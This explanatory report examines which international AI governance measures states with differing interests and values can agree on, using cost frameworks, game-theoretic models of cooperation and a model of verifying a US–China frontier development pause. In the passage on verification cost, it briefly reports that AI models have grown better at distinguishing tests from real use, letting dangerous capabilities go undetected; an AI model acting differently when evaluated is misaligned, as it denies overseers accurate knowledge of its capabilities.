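# Which AI Governance Measures States Can Agree On When Their Interests and Values Differ

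## Measures, states and the costs of agreeing

International AI governance covers the rules, institutions and informal arrangements through which states try to manage artificial intelligence (AI) together. Most law on AI is national, but the technology crosses borders. A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in many others, and the model can cause harm in a country whose regulators never examined it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe this mismatch in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment whose advisory panel includes nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They also note that coordination constrains national sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiments and can require long negotiations among countries with different priorities. Whether states should coordinate on a given matter is therefore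 an open question.

Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Building these models takes very large amounts of compute (the chips and processing used to train and run AI models), which few companies can afford. Proposals for governing frontier AI jointly differ enormously in what they would require of states. Some would require a state only to answer a telephone, while others would require it to stop its own companies from training their best models.

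### The measures under discussion

Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sorted the proposals by function: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits of AI and promoting collective security. The main measures, running roughly from the least to the most intrusive, are these:

- An incident channel is a direct line on which one government warns another of a serious accident or attack involving AI. The United States and China agreed to set one up in September 2026, according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026); in mid-November they were still developing it, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported.
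- A shared scientific report gives governments a common account of what AI can do and how it fails, and leaves policy to them. The *International AI Safety Report* is the leading case.
- In an exchange of testing practice, officials compare how they examine models before release. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that he expected such exchanges with China, in a speech covered by Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state outlet.
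- Capacity building means money, training and regulatory help for states that lack them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes long-term programmes modelled on those of the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization (WTO).
- Incident reporting rules oblige companies to tell a government about failures and dangerous capabilities, and may oblige governments to pass some of this on.
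- Common testing rules oblige developers to run agreed tests before release, for instance of whether a model can help to carry out a cyberattack. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, calls testing before deployment the strongest point of agreement between the two countries.
- Participation reviews and dispute settlement would put each state's conduct under regular assessment and send quarrels to arbitration. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* takes the WTO as a model for both.
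- Red lines prohibit particular capabilities or uses, whoever builds the system.
- Compute thresholds attach duties to any model whose training takes more than a set number of calculations. GCSP discusses a band of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, which is 5 to 50 times the figure usually given for GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023.
- Limits on training would forbid or delay the largest training runs, probably with inspectors to check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) draws on nuclear precedents here: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

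In practice, lighter measures can depend on heavier ones. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin, 2026) points out that governments can pass on only what they know through the US–China incident channel. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The Chinese government has wide authority over its technology companies, but several ministries and agencies share oversight, and no specialised central body tests for AI safety. A channel that carries useful warnings may therefore need a domestic reporting rule, which is harder to get.

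### Where the main players stand

Countries differ greatly in their capacity to build frontier AI. Of the notable models developed in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, according to a count reproduced by Bengio and colleagues. A limit on training would therefore fall almost entirely on these two countries, and mostly on the United States.

The United States has the most to lose from such a limit, and it has a tradition of leaving technology companies alone. China has reason for caution because a freeze would fix it in second place and foreign inspectors might learn how its laboratories work. Its domestic rules are strict, but they serve in large part to control information. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the generative AI regulations that took effect in August 2023 restrict, among other things, content related to the "subversion of state power".

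The European Union has a large market, few frontier developers and a binding law, the AI Act, that aims to protect fundamental rights. Shared testing rules close to its own would require little change from it. Even so, France, Germany and Italy were wary of strict rules for foundation models (the general models on which others build) because they feared stifling innovation. States without frontier developers would give up hardly any development of their own under a limit on training, but they worry about depending on other states. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* describes an "N-2 problem" in which only two of the world's N states can build the whole AI industry for themselves, and either can use the others' dependence against them with little warning. Many such states are therefore interested in access to AI. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, India's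 technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied AI safety to inclusion and asked for fair access to compute and data.

These positions mix interests with values. A state's interests are its security, its income and its lead over rivals. Its values concern which rights AI must respect, how far the government should control what citizens read and say, and how much risk to accept for the sake of progress. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* similarly treats competition between states as a separate obstacle from their differences in ideology, style of government and economic system. Governments with the same values can still compete for the lead, and those with opposed values can both want to be told when a dangerous model has escaped its developer's control. Conflicts over interests and values also have different remedies. Money can compensate a state for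 lost income, but it is much less likely to persuade a government to give up control over political speech or to permit surveillance that its courts forbid.

Interests and values are hard to separate. In China, control of political speech is both a value in official doctrine and an interest of the party in power, and by 2024 policymakers had already relaxed some content rules to avoid holding back the country's industry. It is also unclear whether differing interests or differing values are the greater obstacle to agreement. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that very different forums were arriving at much the same priorities, which suggests that values divide states less than expected. But bodies that work by consensus publish what their members could accept, so some of that convergence comes from the choice of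 documents. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) offers a reason why shared language produces so little: every major player professes support for responsible AI but defers concrete constraints because each wants to lead.

### Three costs

What a state stands to gain or lose from a shared rule comes under three heads.

Divergence cost is what a state loses when it and other states follow different rules on a matter. This is a working definition, as the term does not seem to have a settled one. One form of loss is harm from abroad. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that liability law, which mostly stops at the border, is increasingly inadequate for such harm. Another is regulatory arbitrage, in which firms move to places with laxer rules. States may encourage this, since countries as well as companies use regulation strategically, as Lancieri stresses in *AI regulation*. Loss can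 also come from incompatible systems. ProMarket warns that the cost of complying with several regimes at once can lead AI firms to abandon whole markets. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, use almost the same list to decide which matters deserve international treatment. They add uneven governance capacity, which makes harm from abroad more likely wherever a regulator is weak.

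The nearest precedent comes from trade economics. OECD's *Trade-Related International Regulatory Co-operation* (2016) models two countries that each choose a regulation. A country's net welfare W is the domestic effect D of its rule minus the "heterogeneity-costs" T, the trade losses that arise because its partner's rule is different:

W = D − T

Each country prefers the rule that suits it best at home, which maximises D, but also gains from moving closer to the other country's rule, which lowers T. Divergence cost is broader than T because it includes harms outside trade. For example, a cyberattack launched with a poorly guarded foreign model does the victim great harm but may not appear in any trade account. Divergence cost is therefore harder to measure than T, and the OECD acknowledges that even the size of the trade costs remains largely unknown.

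Adjustment cost is what a state gives up by adopting the shared rule instead of the one it would choose alone, including lost advantage over rivals and compromised values. The political scientist Daniel Drezner based a theory of global regulation on it, summarised in Cato Unbound (2007). He argued that globalisation raises the rewards of coordination but barely affects the cost of changing rules at home, so the great powers will not agree where that cost is high enough. His cases fit the theory fairly well. The United States and the EU coordinated on internet matters where they saw large benefits and had little to change, but disagreed on privacy and speech. On genetically modified crops, they started far apart, and their farmers, biotechnology firms and consumer groups could not easily escape the rules, so two rival standards emerged. Drezner later acknowledged, also in Cato Unbound, that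 adjustment costs may be so high that non-cooperation is the best outcome for everyone.

Adjustment costs also limit how much a group of states can take on together. Alesina, Angeloni and Etro (2005), in *International Unions*, modelled countries that weigh the benefits of common policies against the loss of independent ones. In their model, fewer countries join when they differ more or when the union covers more policies. The OECD expects cooperation to be easier on new regulatory issues than on old ones, because states have no existing rules on the new issues to dismantle. In AI, that advantage shrinks as states pass their own laws.

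Verification cost is what it takes to check that others comply, including the secrets a state exposes when it is checked. Ordinary trade has a mild version. The EU applies a force of 110 newtons in a compression test for small children's toys, Australia and Japan apply 114, and exporters must prove that they meet each market's requirements. For frontier AI, laboratory fees would matter less than the secrets exposed. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector may have to learn where a country's chips are, what they are doing and perhaps how the model works. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) observes that competition gives both states and firms reasons to conceal such capabilities. Even access might not be enough, since Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so that dangerous capabilities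 can go undetected.

### When a state accepts a shared rule

A state accepts a shared rule if the divergence cost it avoids exceeds its adjustment and verification costs:

net gain = divergence cost avoided − adjustment cost − verification cost > 0

Two hypothetical states, A and B, are considering an incident channel and a rule requiring their companies to report dangerous capabilities. All the numbers are invented.

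| Measure | State | Divergence cost avoided | Adjustment cost | Verification cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | A | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Incident channel | B | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Reporting rule, unchecked | A | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Reporting rule, unchecked | B | 6 | 9 | 0 | −3 |
| Reporting rule, checked | A | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Reporting rule, checked | B | 6 | 9 | 2 | −5 |

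Both states gain from the channel, so they accept it. The reporting rule is worth 6 to A, but B would lose 3 and refuses. A can win B's agreement with a side payment, which is money, technology or a concession on another matter given to a state that would otherwise lose. Any payment worth between 3 and 6 leaves both states better off. A payment of 4, for example, leaves A with 2 and B with 1.

If neither state trusts the other's reports and checking costs each of them 2, A's gain falls to 4 and B's loss grows to 5. B would want more than 5 to accept the rule and A would pay less than 4, so no side payment can help. Adopting the rule now leaves the two states worse off by 1 in total. A deal would still have been possible if checking had cost each of them less than 1.5. Tying the checked rule to the incident channel would not make it worth adopting, because the two measures together are worth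 6 to the two states and the channel alone is worth 7.

Real costs have no common unit, especially where values are at stake, and a government may misjudge its own. They also change. The divergence cost that A avoids depends on which other states join, because firms can move to laxer states that stay outside, and harm can still come from those states. It also depends on the content of the rule. States can sometimes avoid much of the divergence cost without adopting identical rules, which is why *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* recommends compatible procedures over uniform ones. A disaster can also suddenly change a government's estimate of its costs. Chatham House (2026), the London policy institute, expects that rapid progress on AI governance may have to wait until inaction becomes too costly to ignore, and cites the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which led to agreement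 on international norms of nuclear safety.

Passing the test makes a state willing to join but does not ensure that it will comply. B might take A's payment, sign, and then let its companies keep quiet. Whether B would gain by doing so depends on the kind of problem the two states face. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks that many advocates of AI safety misjudge the problem by treating international governance as mere coordination.

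## Theories of when states cooperate and when talks stall

Leicht's complaint depends on a distinction between agreements that only have to settle on a rule and agreements that also have to prevent cheating. Stein drew this distinction with simple games in a 1982 article that became a chapter of *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990). In each game, two states each choose between two actions. The games leave out most of diplomacy, but they show whether a state that has signed an agreement would still want to keep it.

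### Coordination, cheating and fear

In a coordination problem, states gain from following the same rule and have no reason to break it once it is set, but they may disagree about which rule to choose. Suppose states A and B must each adopt one of two formats for reporting AI incidents, X or Y. A prefers X and B prefers Y, but both would rather share either format than use incompatible ones. The table below shows the payoffs from MathWorld's *Battle of the Sexes*, the textbook version of this game, with A's payoff first in each cell.

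| | B adopts X | B adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts X | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A adopts Y | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both states have adopted X, B still prefers Y, but switching alone would reduce its payoff from 2 to 0. An agreement therefore only has to pick a format and announce it. Stein's examples include traffic conventions and the common railway gauge in Western Europe. A state that abandons such a rule does so openly, to get the other to adopt the rule it prefers, so inspectors would have no hidden violations to look for.

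A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which all gain from mutual restraint but each gains more by breaking it while the others comply. Here the two states have agreed to a limit on some weapon:

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A breaks it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B each get 1 more by breaking the limit, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. An agreement will hold only if it defines exactly what counts as cheating and allows each side to detect it quickly. Stein's cases are the US–Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and the International Coffee Agreement, in which exporters shared out the market. Both needed elaborate rules on monitoring, unlike an agreement on a railway gauge.

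An assurance problem is a situation in which each state prefers restraint if the others restrain themselves, and breaks it only from fear that they will not:

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A breaks it | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best by keeping the limit if B keeps it too. With these numbers, A should comply whenever it thinks B is at least 50% likely to comply. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would do better by breaking the limit however likely B was to comply. Stein thought that states in an assurance problem would need no formal regime as long as each knew the other's preferences. But some governments insist on treaties before they extradite criminals, because they want assurance that the other side will reciprocate.

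However, it is hard for a state to know the other's preferences. The last two tables differ only in whether a state prefers cheating or restraint when its partner complies. A government that planned to cheat would claim to prefer restraint, just as an honest one would. Even in an assurance problem, states may therefore have to accept some burden of verification to find out which game they are playing.

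The kind of problem also affects which forum suits it. Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, argued that multilateral organisations can solve coordination problems efficiently but are poorly suited to problems where states are tempted to cheat. She added that, within these limits, powerful states choose the institutions that serve them. Her argument implies that a large UN body could help states agree on a reporting format but would be a poor place to enforce a limit on AI training.

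### Fighting over the terms

Stephen Krasner thought that many scholars, by concentrating on cheating, had missed the more common obstacle to cooperation. His *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) studied broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite observation of the earth. States in these areas disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements in which no state can do better without another doing worse. Power decided many of these disputes. In the incident-format game, a large state could adopt X, and the small one would have to follow.

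In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) objected to treating coordination and cheating as alternative problems. Negotiators can write almost any treaty in several ways, so states first have to bargain over its terms. Most treaties then give some party a reason to cheat. He also pointed out that the games don't specify what states want. An analyst has to supply the preferences, and most of the dispute is then about whether they are the right ones.

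His own model has two phases. In the first, two states choose between two deals. Each prefers a different one, but both prefer either deal to none. They hold out until one gives in, and meanwhile each loses *c* from the lack of cooperation. In the second phase, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal. A state that cheats gains *a* until the other side notices, after a detection lag Δ, and cooperation then ends for good. Both states discount the future at a rate *r*. When *r* is low, they care a great deal about later years, which theorists call a long "shadow of the future".

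A state that receives *z* a year from the deal will keep it if

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Compliance is thus easier when states are patient, cheating is detected quickly and gains them little, and a breakdown of the deal would hurt them. It is harder when the deal is lopsided, because the state with the smaller *z* has less to lose if the deal breaks down.

Earlier theorists had already argued that repeated dealings let states deter cheating by threatening to respond in kind. Fearon gives the example of two powers that each implicitly threaten to shoot down the other's spy satellites if they lose their own. Stein doubted that such threats would often work, because states can disappear and the stakes may be too high for a government to risk being cheated even once.

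Fearon's new result concerned the first phase. Let *x* and *y* be the yearly value to one state of its better and its worse deal, on a scale where the two states' benefits add up to 1. Unless one of them gives in immediately, the average wait for an agreement is

T = (x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

A lower *r* makes the wait longer. A patient state has reason to hold out for a better deal because it will benefit from that deal for many years, and another year of delay matters little to it. The table shows both effects, using values from one of Fearon's examples (x = 1, y = 0 and a cost of 5 for each state) and an invented value of 20 for the gain from cheating.

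| Yearly discount rate | Longest detection lag at which the loser in the bargaining still complies | Average wait for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 2 months |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1 year |
| 2% | 11 years | 5 years |

Patience lengthens both by the same factor. At 10%, the states settle within a year about 63% of the time. Fearon also found that they settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will be short-lived. This may help explain why central banks can agree on a currency intervention in a weekend, while the rules of a trade regime take years to negotiate. A temporary AI agreement should likewise be easier to reach than a permanent one, provided its terms do not set a precedent.

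In a second version of the model, neither state knows how much delay hurts the other. Each therefore holds out partly to show that it can tolerate delay, and the state with less to lose if talks fail tends to get the terms it wants.

The weakest assumption is that only two deals are possible, since real negotiators can compromise between them. When they can compromise and know each other's costs, the standard models predict immediate agreement. When they do not know each other's costs, only some models predict long stand-offs, and Fearon conceded that bargaining theory gives no clear answer. He thought domestic politics might make new offers difficult, since a leader has to win over ministries and interest groups each time.

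His argument also changes how one should read the diplomatic record. If governments expect that nobody could enforce an agreement, they have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms. They may talk about monitoring, sign something vague or not negotiate at all. Studies of serious negotiations will then find few worries about cheating, because those worries have already kept governments from seriously negotiating the hardest subjects. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for example, found little sign that fear of cheating hampered the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, but that summit concerned economic policy among allies and is weaker evidence about arms talks. Similarly, the signatories of a vague declaration on AI may not want a binding rule, or they may want one and see no way to check compliance.

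### When a rival's gain matters

So far each state has cared only about its own payoff. Relative gains are what a state gains compared with a rival, as distinct from what it gains in itself. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states in a world without a common government must worry about them, since today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He expressed a state's utility U as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap. Suppose that an agreement gives A 3 and B 6. If k is 0.5, A's utility is 1.5 and it accepts. If k is 2, its utility is −3 and it refuses an agreement that would have made it better off in absolute terms.

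Under the same formula, B can close the gap by transferring 1.5 to A. Both then have 4.5 and should accept however large k is. Relative gains should therefore block an agreement only when states cannot even out the benefits. Under Fearon's stricter definition, a relative-gains problem exists only if, under every possible division, some state fears that its partner will grow stronger and later use that strength against it, because the partner cannot credibly promise not to. He judged Grieco's evidence from US–European talks on non-tariff trade barriers to be slim by this standard, because it showed hard bargaining over the benefits without much fear of future coercion.

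Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell both replied to Grieco in 1991. Snidal showed that the problem is severe mainly when there are only two states and they care about little except the gap between them. With more states, a deal that leaves A behind B can still put A ahead of everyone else. In the same deal with k at 2, if A instead compares itself with the average of nine other states, eight of which gain nothing, that average is about 0.67 and A's utility rises from −3 to about 7.7. Powell traced the concern to how much a state would lose by using force. If it would lose little enough for war to be a real option, it can turn a relative gain into conquest, and its partner has good reason to refuse an unequal deal. If war would bring very heavy losses, the two states can cooperate without paying much attention to the gap.

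Frontier AI looks like Snidal's exception, since the United States and China account for most of the notable models. Whether Powell's condition holds is less certain, because it depends on whether a lead in AI would make coercion easy, and the answer will vary by measure. Exchanging warnings about accidents shifts little power, but a limit on training could lock in or reverse a military advantage, so the objection is strongest for training limits.

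### Great powers and the cost of changing rules

Drezner's theory, which explains global regulation by the great powers' adjustment costs, also predicts what happens when they disagree. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), he sorted outcomes by two conflicts of interest, one among the great powers and the other between them and the remaining states:

| | Great powers' interests are close | Great powers' interests are far apart |
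|---|---|---|
| Other states' interests are close to a great power's | Harmonised standards | Rival standards |
| Other states' interests are far from the great powers' | Club standards | Sham standards |

With harmonised standards, nearly everyone adopts the same rule and keeps it, as with the internet's technical protocols. Club standards begin with an agreement among the great powers, which then use access to their markets to bring others in. Drezner put online intellectual property protection in this category. Rival standards appear when each great power recruits followers for its own rule, as happened with data privacy. Sham standards exist on paper, with no serious monitoring, and each government goes on regulating as it likes. Drezner's example was internet censorship.

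The typology is useful because it distinguishes a split into blocs, which still gives firms and governments real rules to follow, from a sham standard, which changes nothing. The two failures can look alike from outside. The theory also implies that broad membership cannot make a rule effective if the great powers disagree on it.

Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe had already questioned how much power explains. In their 2003 study of product standards, they stressed how well a country's standards bodies fit with the international ones. European firms could make their preferences known internationally through an orderly hierarchy of organisations. The American system was fragmented, so American firms more often had to adapt to standards that others had shaped. A state with well-organised standards bodies can therefore win terms that its market size alone would not secure. This organisation matters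 most for technical rules, because someone has to write the first draft.

Drezner's theory is also difficult to apply to AI. He measured power by the size of a state's internal market, and in 2007 he counted only the United States and the European Union as great powers. For frontier AI, one must add China and ask whether control of chips and models matters more than market size. If it does, the EU's status as a great power is doubtful.

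### What good compliance can hide

Sham standards raise the wider problem of how to measure cooperation. Many scholars had found that states generally keep their treaties and that enforcement has little to do with it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered in 1996 that states might be complying only because the treaties required very little. They focused on an agreement's depth, which is how much it changes states' behavior from what it would have been otherwise.

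Suppose a government would test 80% of its country's frontier models without a treaty. If it signs a treaty that requires 80%, it complies perfectly, but the treaty has a depth of zero. If it instead signs a treaty that requires 100% and tests 95%, it is in breach, but the treaty has raised testing by 15 percentage points. Judging the treaties by their violations would favor the first, even though only the second increased testing.

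Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that deeper agreements usually increase the temptation to cheat and so need stronger penalties. States that expect weak enforcement will choose shallow terms. Fearon observed that this resembles his own point about selection, which is that negotiators have already removed the terms they could not enforce by the time a treaty exists.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes had earlier defended a more hopeful view. They noted that governments would hardly put so much effort into negotiating and drafting treaties if they did not expect them to constrain anyone. They attributed most violations to unclear language or a lack of administrative capacity, and argued that in such cases helping states comply works better than punishing them. This is plausible when a ministry cannot find enough engineers to test an AI model, but less so when a government has a strong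 motive to conceal one. The two sides of this debate are partly describing different treaties. Compliance rates cannot settle their disagreement, because measuring a treaty's depth requires an estimate of what a state would have done without the treaty.

### Why large agreements tend to do little

Enforcement is harder still when many states share the benefits. A self-enforcing agreement is one that every party prefers to keep without an outside authority to compel it. The economist Scott Barrett applied the idea to environmental treaties in 1994, using two conditions that economists had first devised for price-fixing cartels:

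- Internal stability: no member gains by leaving.
- External stability: no outsider gains by joining.

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews the large literature that followed. In the standard model, members of a coalition choose their emissions to maximise their joint welfare, while each outsider maximises its own. Barrett's paper and another from the same period found that, without additional incentives, typically only two or three countries join. Later authors found that, under a common assumption about the shape of costs and benefits, at most four would join, however many countries there are.

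A simple model similar to Barrett's shows why. Suppose 100 identical states can each make one contribution to a common good. A contribution costs the state that makes it 2.5 and gives every state a benefit of 1, so no state contributes alone. Three states will contribute together, because each gains 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one of them left, the other two would stop contributing and the leaver would get nothing, so it stays. A fourth state would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by joining, but it already gets 3 as an outsider, so it does not join. The coalition is stable with 3 members out of 100.

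| Cost of a contribution | Stable coalition | Total gain achieved | Total gain if all contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 states | 292.5 | 9,750 |
| 79.5 | 80 states | 1,640 | 2,050 |

When contributions cost little, universal cooperation would be enormously valuable, but the states achieve only 3% of the possible gains. When contributions cost a lot, they achieve 80% of much smaller possible gains. Barrett reached the same pessimistic conclusion in his own model, where a self-enforcing agreement can attract many members only when cooperation adds little to what states would do anyway.

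Whether a state stays in an agreement depends on how the others would respond if it left. If all 100 states contribute at a cost of 2.5, each gets 97.5. A state that leaves while the others stay gets 99. If its departure makes the whole agreement collapse, it gets nothing, so it will stay. Grabisch and colleagues explain that all countries can keep cooperating in models that assume such a collapse. But the threat is severe, and the remaining members would hurt themselves by carrying it out. Other theorists take a middle course and assume that a state considers who else might leave after it does.

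Grabisch and colleagues also list ways scholars have tried to enlarge the coalition, including transfers of money, links to other issues, punishments and a minimum number of ratifications. In their own example, a cost for leaving can produce a larger stable agreement. Modest targets also attract more members, but the agreement then requires less of each. Randall Stone and his co-authors found a similar trade-off in a model of repeated contributions to a public good, where a smaller leading state forms a broad coalition whose members each give little.

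These models assume identical states, which is a poor fit for the AI industry. In climate policy, a coalition of three countries out of 100 would leave most emissions untouched. A small coalition on AI would be much less of a failure, because two countries could cover most frontier development. Differences among states do not always help. In one study that Grabisch and colleagues discuss, large coalitions formed only by including countries that contributed little to the common good, so emissions barely fell.

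### Total effort, weakest link and best effort

Barrett's pessimism applies to goods that depend on everyone's combined contributions. In later work he distinguished these from goods that depend on the weakest contributor or on the single best effort. The three respond very differently to the same change. Suppose that three states make efforts of 5, 3 and 1:

| What the good depends on | Amount supplied | If the weakest state adds 1 | If the strongest state adds 1 |
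|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Single best effort | 5 | 5 | 6 |

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and several partners, applies the concept of a public good to AI safety. People can use a public good without leaving less for others, and nobody can stop them from using it. A stable climate is the usual example. AI safety is partly a public good, because a method for preventing accidents may protect people in countries that paid nothing for it. Companies and states may therefore spend too little on safety and wait for others to do the work.

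In their account, common standards for assessing safety depend on total effort. They compare such standards to the regulation of ozone-damaging chemicals, which needed both producing and consuming countries to take part, and warn that without common standards developers may move to places with lighter rules. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link good, because a dangerous model could come from whichever jurisdiction monitors least carefully, much as a disease may spread from the country with the poorest surveillance. Fundamental research, such as work on proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, depends on the best effort, because one breakthrough could serve everyone.

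Each category has its own remedy. States are tempted to free ride on goods that depend on total effort, and Barrett's stability conditions apply to these goods in full. A capable state gains nothing by neglecting a weakest-link good, because that would reduce its own protection. The more likely problem is that a state lacks the means to contribute, and a side payment in money or training may be enough to solve it. A best-effort good may not need a treaty. Blomquist and colleagues cite Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", whose members benefit so much from a good that they will supply it whatever others do. They add that great powers acting separately may still speed up the race between them.

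States may find it harder to share safety research than to produce it. Some of this research also makes models more capable, so a state will hesitate to give it to a rival. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may improve human oversight but also help developers build more powerful systems. Blomquist and colleagues consider testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms easier to separate from capabilities than research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The first three are therefore better candidates for exchange between rivals.

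The paper is a research agenda, and it acknowledges possible problems with its own framing. Describing safety as a good for everyone may blur the responsibility of the few companies and states that build the most dangerous systems. Poorer countries may also suspect that a duty owed to all humanity will slow their own development, as many did in the climate negotiations. The categories can also mislead, since a single measure may fall under more than one. For example, a testing rule needs a good test, which one laboratory might invent, but it also needs every relevant state to apply it.

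| Theory | Agreement is likely when | Agreement stalls when |
|---|---|---|
| Game types (Stein, Martin) | The rule keeps itself once set, or others can see a breach quickly | Each state gains from secret cheating and cannot observe the others |
| Bargaining over terms (Krasner, Fearon) | The possible deals differ little and delay hurts both sides | The rule will last, the terms matter greatly and each side thinks that it can outwait the other |
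| Relative gains (Grieco, with the limits set by Snidal and Powell) | Many states take part, or force is too costly to use | Two rivals face each other and one could turn its gain into coercion |
| Adjustment costs (Drezner) | The great powers would have little to change at home | Their domestic rules and industries pull them far apart |
| Depth (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom) | The terms ask for little, or strong penalties support them | The terms ask for much and nobody will punish a breach |
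| Self-enforcing coalitions (Barrett, Grabisch and colleagues) | A few states can supply most of the benefit, or leaving is costly | Many states must contribute and each can enjoy the benefit from outside |
| Kinds of public good (Barrett, Blomquist and colleagues) | One state's effort is enough, or richer states can help the weakest | The good depends on everyone's effort, or sharing it would strengthen a rival |

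## Formal models of AI races and agreements

Fearon warned that simple games leave the analyst to supply the states' preferences. Several recent models of AI races do this by assigning values to winning, losing and surviving the race, and then calculate whether two rivals could agree to hold back. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the fullest worked example, because it also assigns a value to the burden of checking compliance.

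### The price of deterring a secret advance

Gan starts from Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. In Gan's own example, the pause lasts 36 months. Both states stop research that makes models more capable but continue safety research. At each review date, each state decides whether to keep pausing or to advance in secret.

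Survival is worth 1 to a state, and control of the technology is worth another 4, which the two states share equally if both pause or both race. A catastrophe wipes out both values. Gan sets its probability at 10% if neither state advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Development costs a state 0.8 and pausing costs it 0.2. These inputs produce four payoffs:

| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the state |
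|---|---|---|
| It breaks out while the rival pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both cooperate by pausing | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gains 1.5 if both pause instead of racing, but it could gain another 0.7 by cheating, so without monitoring both race.

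Suppose that inspectors would detect a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The other state has a response window of *w* months, after which the cheat has succeeded. The chance of a finding within that window is 1 − e^(−mw). If a finding comes in time, the other state restarts its own programme and both end up in a race worth 1.0. Otherwise the cheat gets 3.2. A state will therefore comply if

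2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

Rearranging this gives mw ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383, so the least monitoring that deters cheating is

m_min = 0.383 / w

With a window of 12 months, that is 0.0319 findings a month, which would give inspectors only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. This is enough because a detected cheat would get 1.0 instead of 3.2, and a 32% risk of losing that 2.2 cancels out the 0.7 gain from cheating.

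Deterrence of this kind would reassure a government only if it trusted its rival to calculate the same way. If the rival cheated anyway, it would go undetected 68% of the time. A 90% chance of catching it would require about six times as much monitoring.

The most that states will pay sets the other limit. Each unit of *m* costs each state 27 in the baseline, and a state will sign only if cooperation still beats racing after that expense:

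2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0, so m_max = 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.0556

An agreement is possible only if m_min is no greater than m_max, which requires a response window of at least 0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months. With a shorter window, monitoring could still deter cheating, but the verification cost would exceed the states' total gain from not racing. The verification cost of a 90% chance of detection would be far too high even at the start of the pause.

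### Why the agreement expires

The window shrinks during the pause, even if both states comply perfectly. In the baseline, the follower is six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its early progress from diffusion, the spread of the leader's discoveries. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so a follower that cheated on the first day would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. Compute keeps doubling every six months while research is paused. A secret programme that began later would therefore have more chips and catch up sooner, even though the visible gap had not changed.

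| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters | Gain over racing after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | −0.30 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, roughly halfway through the pause. From then on, neither state would pay for enough monitoring to deter the other from cheating.

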